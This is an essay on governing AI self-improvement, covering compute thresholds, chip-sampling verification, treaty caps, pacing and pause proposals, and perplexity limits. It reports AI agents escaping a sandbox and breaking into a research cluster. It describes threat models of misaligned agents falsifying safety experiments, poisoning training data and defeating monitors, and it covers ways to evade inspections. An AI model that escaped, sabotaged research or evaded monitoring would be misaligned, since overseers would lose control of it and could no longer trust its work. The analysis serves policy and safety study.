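Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the best-known reply to the argument from efficiency in 2023. They argue that better methods let more people reach a given ability (the "access effect") but also let the developers with the most compute go further (the "performance effect"). A new dangerous ability will therefore usually appear first at a large developer, where regulators can look for it, and everyone else gets some time to prepare. This is a good defence of thresholds as an early warning, but it doesn't show that they can keep an ability from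 spreading.

Another gap in the thresholds is that they count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord points out that developers increasingly improve results by letting a model work on a problem for longer. A model below the threshold might then match one above it. K3 could generate about 48 trillion tokens with 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither law would count that compute unless the output was used to train another model.

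But Ord also expects this shift to make stolen weights less valuable to a holder with little hardware. If a model needs a thousand times as much computation to do its best work, a thief with one server may be unable to use its strongest abilities. Controls on chips and cloud services would then restrain small holders more, even as training thresholds became less informative to regulators.

### Verifying training runs

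A threshold works only if someone can tell whether a developer has crossed it. Companies can report their own figures, but rival governments would be unlikely to trust figures from each other's companies. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how inspectors could check compliance.

Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a detailed record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which run produced the weights. They could check that the developer's record was accurate by repeating short stretches of the training. They would also need to track chips from the factory so that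 nobody could build up a secret stock.

Random sampling is much more likely to detect large runs than small ones. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,600 of them for five months to train a model of K3's size. If those chips keep their fingerprints and inspectors check 100 chips at random, the inspectors have about an 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,600. With 300 checks, the chance is over 99 per cent. If the company uses only eight chips, 300 checks have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one.

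Those eight chips could run a copy of K3 but couldn't train its successor in any reasonable time. Inspectors using Shavit's design can thus tell whether a state is building on stolen weights with a large training run, provided the state lets them in. They might also use fingerprints to identify a stolen model that somebody was only running, if they knew its weights. The holder could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, and a thief would have good reason to keep the machines out of the inspection system.

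No government requires this kind of verification in 2026. It would need changes to chip software and a register of chips. It would also need agreement on what inspectors may see, because training records contain many of the algorithmic insights that companies try to protect.

### Caps agreed by treaty

States could go beyond reporting and agree not to train models above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement of this kind in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of all clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents. No government has adopted it.

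Moonshot could not have trained K3 under that cap. The limit on clusters matters more now that K3's weights are public. The smallest B300 machine that can run the model has about 18 H100 equivalents, just enough to fall under the draft's monitoring system, so inspectors would at least have grounds to ask what it was being used for. This proposal would restrict small holders more than any other here. But someone could still load the weights into the memory of a large server without AI chips and run K3 at perhaps a few words a second. That would be too slow for much research but fast enough to write fraudulent emails.

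A treaty could also restrict the connections between chips. Sastry and colleagues mention physical limits on networking that would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others. This would make a large training run very slow, but companies could still serve finished models. A thief could also still run a stolen model, since K3 needs only eight well-connected chips.

Developers might get around limits on clusters by spreading a training run over many sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own version of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange and average their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in their tests. But each site still has to hold a full version of the model. Ordinary training of K3 takes about 45 terabytes of memory, or twenty servers' worth. A site that large would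 have some 350 H100 equivalents, far above the draft treaty's limit. Splitting one version of the model across sites would avoid this problem, but the sites would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections. Spreading out training therefore weakens a rule aimed only at giant data centres much more than it weakens a rule that covers clusters as small as one server.

A cap on compute, like any other threshold, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by also restricting research on better algorithms, which goes well beyond controlling compute.

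### The cost to ordinary users

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but list many ways it could go wrong. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and control over chips could concentrate power in a few governments and companies. They recommend that controls exclude small-scale computing, protect privacy by design, undergo regular review, and apply only to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

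The exemption for small-scale computing is sensible for a policy aimed at training. No university should need permission to run a modest experiment, and supporters of open weights want to protect users such as a hospital that runs an open model on its own server to keep patient records private. But a criminal group might rent the same kind of server to run K3, and the exemption would cover both users unless someone checks who they are.

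Checking the identity of customers who rent data-centre machines seems reasonable, because it makes large-scale crime harder and adds little burden, since the cloud company already knows who pays the bill. Requiring licences for chip sales to whole countries is more burdensome. A university or start-up in Brazil or Malaysia may now have to wait for an American official's approval because smugglers have used other companies in the region, and some buyers will turn to Chinese chips instead.

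Restricting access to compute would become harder to justify as models shrink. Once a gaming computer could run a model as capable as K3, governments would have to register graphics cards, or monitor what their owners did with them, to restrain a fairly small number of criminals. Few voters would accept that, and it would probably fail anyway because people already own so many of these cards.

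## Proposals to limit how developers use AI to build AI

Security for weights and controls on chip sales are meant to keep AI from people other than its developers, so they do little to restrain the developers themselves, who usually have the copy with the most compute. Laws with training thresholds do apply to developers, but the thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of how much of the research AI did. A third group of proposals directly addresses developers' use of AI in research.

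Ord gives reasons to worry about self-improvement inside a company even if nobody steals anything. It would probably speed up the creation of risks more than efforts to reduce them. A single misaligned model could deliberately corrupt every model that came after it. Larger jumps between releases would also give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### Four minimum safeguards

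In 2024, scientists from several countries called for a red line that would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. It remained unclear what meaningful approval would involve beyond a formal sign-off, which a manager could give to hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day without reading them.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out what companies should have in place before AI does most of the research. They propose two safeguards for each of two thresholds. The group includes researchers in China, the United States and Canada, and drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

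A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have reached it. If its researchers got four times as much done with Claude, as they estimated in March 2026, losing Claude would cut their output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would cut it by about half. Anthropic thinks the estimate is somewhat too high, but any gain above twofold would meet the threshold.

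By then, people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it considers them safe. Clymer and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, or plant dangerous goals in the artificial data used to train the next model. Staff therefore need to inspect training data and experimental code, and shouldn't let AI systems judge the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems.

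This gets harder as agents write more of the code. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where a Claude model now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. These checks are useful, but they can't replace human understanding unless the company has good evidence that the model wouldn't let a flaw through on purpose.

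The second safeguard is a reliable way to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or researching how to defeat the company's monitors. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring, limits on compute for experiments, and a plan for shutting down suspicious agents. These measures have to work even against agents that try to get around them.

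Large misuse of compute should be easier to find than small misuse. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. Secretly training a model of K3's size over five months would take about 0.4 per cent of that, which careful accounting could reveal. Running 32 instances of K3 would take only 0.002 per cent. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research cluster in July were already running with the company's permission, so a search for unauthorised training runs might have missed them.

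A company reaches the second threshold when its agents could, within about a year, give AI catastrophic abilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run.

That compute limit is generous. If K3 stands in for a leading model, OpenAI could do 100 such runs in about a month with the chips it had at the end of 2025. The state with a quarter of China's compute would need three and a half months, and the criminal group that spends $10 million a year would need 460 years. A large laboratory could therefore cross the second threshold with a model whose weights would still be of little use to a small thief for self-improvement.

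Before reaching this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. In 2025 the American and British government institutes tested models only before release. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing internal models continuously, interviewing technical staff, and perhaps creating new legal powers to intervene.

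The fourth safeguard is security that can stop well-funded attackers and the company's own AI systems from taking the weights. Clymer and colleagues compare escaped agents that keep improving themselves to ticking time bombs, because the agents might take months or years to become dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3, well short of this standard.

The group calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they don't oblige anyone to act. It also warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits until it reaches a threshold to start preparing will probably be too late.

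### Speed limits and waiting periods

Ord lists a wider range of possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise each month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Companies could adopt these voluntarily or governments could require them, but Ord doesn't work out the details. Monitoring and human control resemble the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues propose. A company might manage both without slowing down much, whereas a monthly limit on capability gains or an enforced pause is meant to slow it down. A ban could, for example, cover training methods that stop a model from reasoning in the readable text that monitors rely on.

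Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most specific proposal for a speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

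Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

Ord's theorem implies that a fixed minimum wait between rounds would prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. How much the wait slows progress depends on how long each round would take without it. The table assumes that work on each model can begin only once the previous model is available for research.

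| Wait after each model | Rounds a year if building a model takes 60 days | Rounds a year if building a model takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 73 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 19 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait would cut the number of rounds by a fifth if models took two months to build, but by three-quarters if they took five days. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could continue the research with its previous model.

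*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. It compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes that self-improvement would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks. The criticism seems fair while models take months to build. A short wait would matter more if each new model took very little time to build, but a company would then also have stronger reasons to drop a voluntary rule.

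### Anthropic's call for an option to pause

In June 2026, nearly six months before Amodei announced the waiting period, Anthropic had suggested something more ambitious in *When AI builds itself*. The report describes three futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends mainly on compute. Anthropic thought the second was the most likely, but said the third could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

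It concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable models, so that society and safety research could keep up. Anthropic did not announce a pause, but said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

Some critics suspected commercial motives. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, observed that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company that would keep taking in billions in revenue. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. But Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the proposal less far-fetched than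 it would have seemed even a short time before.

Whether a pause favours the market leader depends on where developers must stop. If they all stop where they are, the leader can go on selling the best model, but if they may all advance to the same fixed level, its rivals can catch up and it loses its advantage. Anthropic asked for developers to stop "under the same conditions", which could mean either.

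A conditional promise also costs a developer nothing until someone meets the conditions. Anthropic did something more expensive in November by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though investors don't seem to have expected much of a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh.

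### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

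For a common measure, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, an idea that Jakub Pachocki had put forward the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To calculate it, testers run the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each of the N tokens that really came next:

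log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss when the model has had no further training.

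Developers would agree on a perplexity limit. Each would promise not to train a model that scored below it until the developer's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The developer could then continue training to the next limit. Developers track loss during pretraining, so they would know when a model was getting close.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws because it still applies to developers whose better methods reach the same perplexity with less compute. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

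Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

First, loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures also show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

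Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. They could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by saving some of their best code data for a later stage of training. Developers normally want a low loss, so existing safeguards against cheating on tests are designed to catch attempts to make a model look better than it is.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

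Comparing companies is also difficult, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log-probability of −300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.2, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it secret.

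Kaplan would use loss alongside measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. If developers had to stop at whichever limit they reached first, o3 could have triggered a capability limit. The last measure is closest to what the restrictions are for, but it is hard to agree on. For example, people dispute how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI.

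### What three American bills would allow

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on the most capable AI models, but none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they would do about research inside companies.

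Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, including for how companies use AI in their own research. The regulator could still block a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop a company from using the model internally while it waited. Anthropic, for example, has internally used a model it had no plans to release. A slow approval process could widen the gap between the models a developer uses for research and those everyone else can buy.

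The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest on both the internal use of models and the pace of AI development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how researchers used unreleased models. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI originally hoped to build an AI system that could do research on its own.

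### Whether one developer's restraint helps

Anthropic and OpenAI both think restraint works best when developers agree on it. Anthropic says a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but would not create the wider discussion that is missing. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Constantin reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its sandbox, "at a real competitive cost".

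If only one developer pauses, the delay to AI progress depends on how far ahead that developer is. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for one month, the next level of capability arrives a month later. If it pauses for six months, a rival reaches that level first, so the delay is only two months. The delay may be longer if the rival depends on distilling the leader's models or copying its methods.

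Open-weight models complicate a joint pause in a similar way. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model in early December, so a long pause by closed developers alone might let open developers reach the frontier. Open developers would probably progress more slowly without new closed models to learn from, but the agreement would still not last unless it included Chinese developers.

Restraint by one company has other benefits that don't depend on its rivals. A misaligned model with a million chips can do damage even if competitors have similar models, and a pause gives the company time to find the fault. Also, nobody can steal a model that the company hasn't trained yet. Short pauses to fix known problems therefore seem worthwhile even without an agreement. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards (The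 Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

Amodei argues that good practices can also spread through competition. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

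### What a joint limit would have to verify

According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic considers checking a pause harder than checking many weapons treaties, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the same chips have many ordinary uses. A developer that cheated could take the lead while the others waited. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

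Inspectors could look for large training runs by sampling chips. To check a perplexity limit, they would also need to test each new model before post-training, on text the developer had never seen, and make sure the developer wasn't hiding a second model.

Limits on internal use would be harder still to check. From outside, a chip looks much the same whether it is running a model that writes research code or one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors would need the company's records of what its agents did, and enough access to notice if some were missing. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. American and Chinese laboratories have no comparable arrangement with each other, though the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

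Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow AI development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The governments behind such a body would have mixed motives because they also want capable models for themselves. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

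Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as using AI to build AI. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait lets safety researchers use the new model straight away. If they discover a better way to train models to follow instructions, the company's next model will probably be more capable as well as safer.
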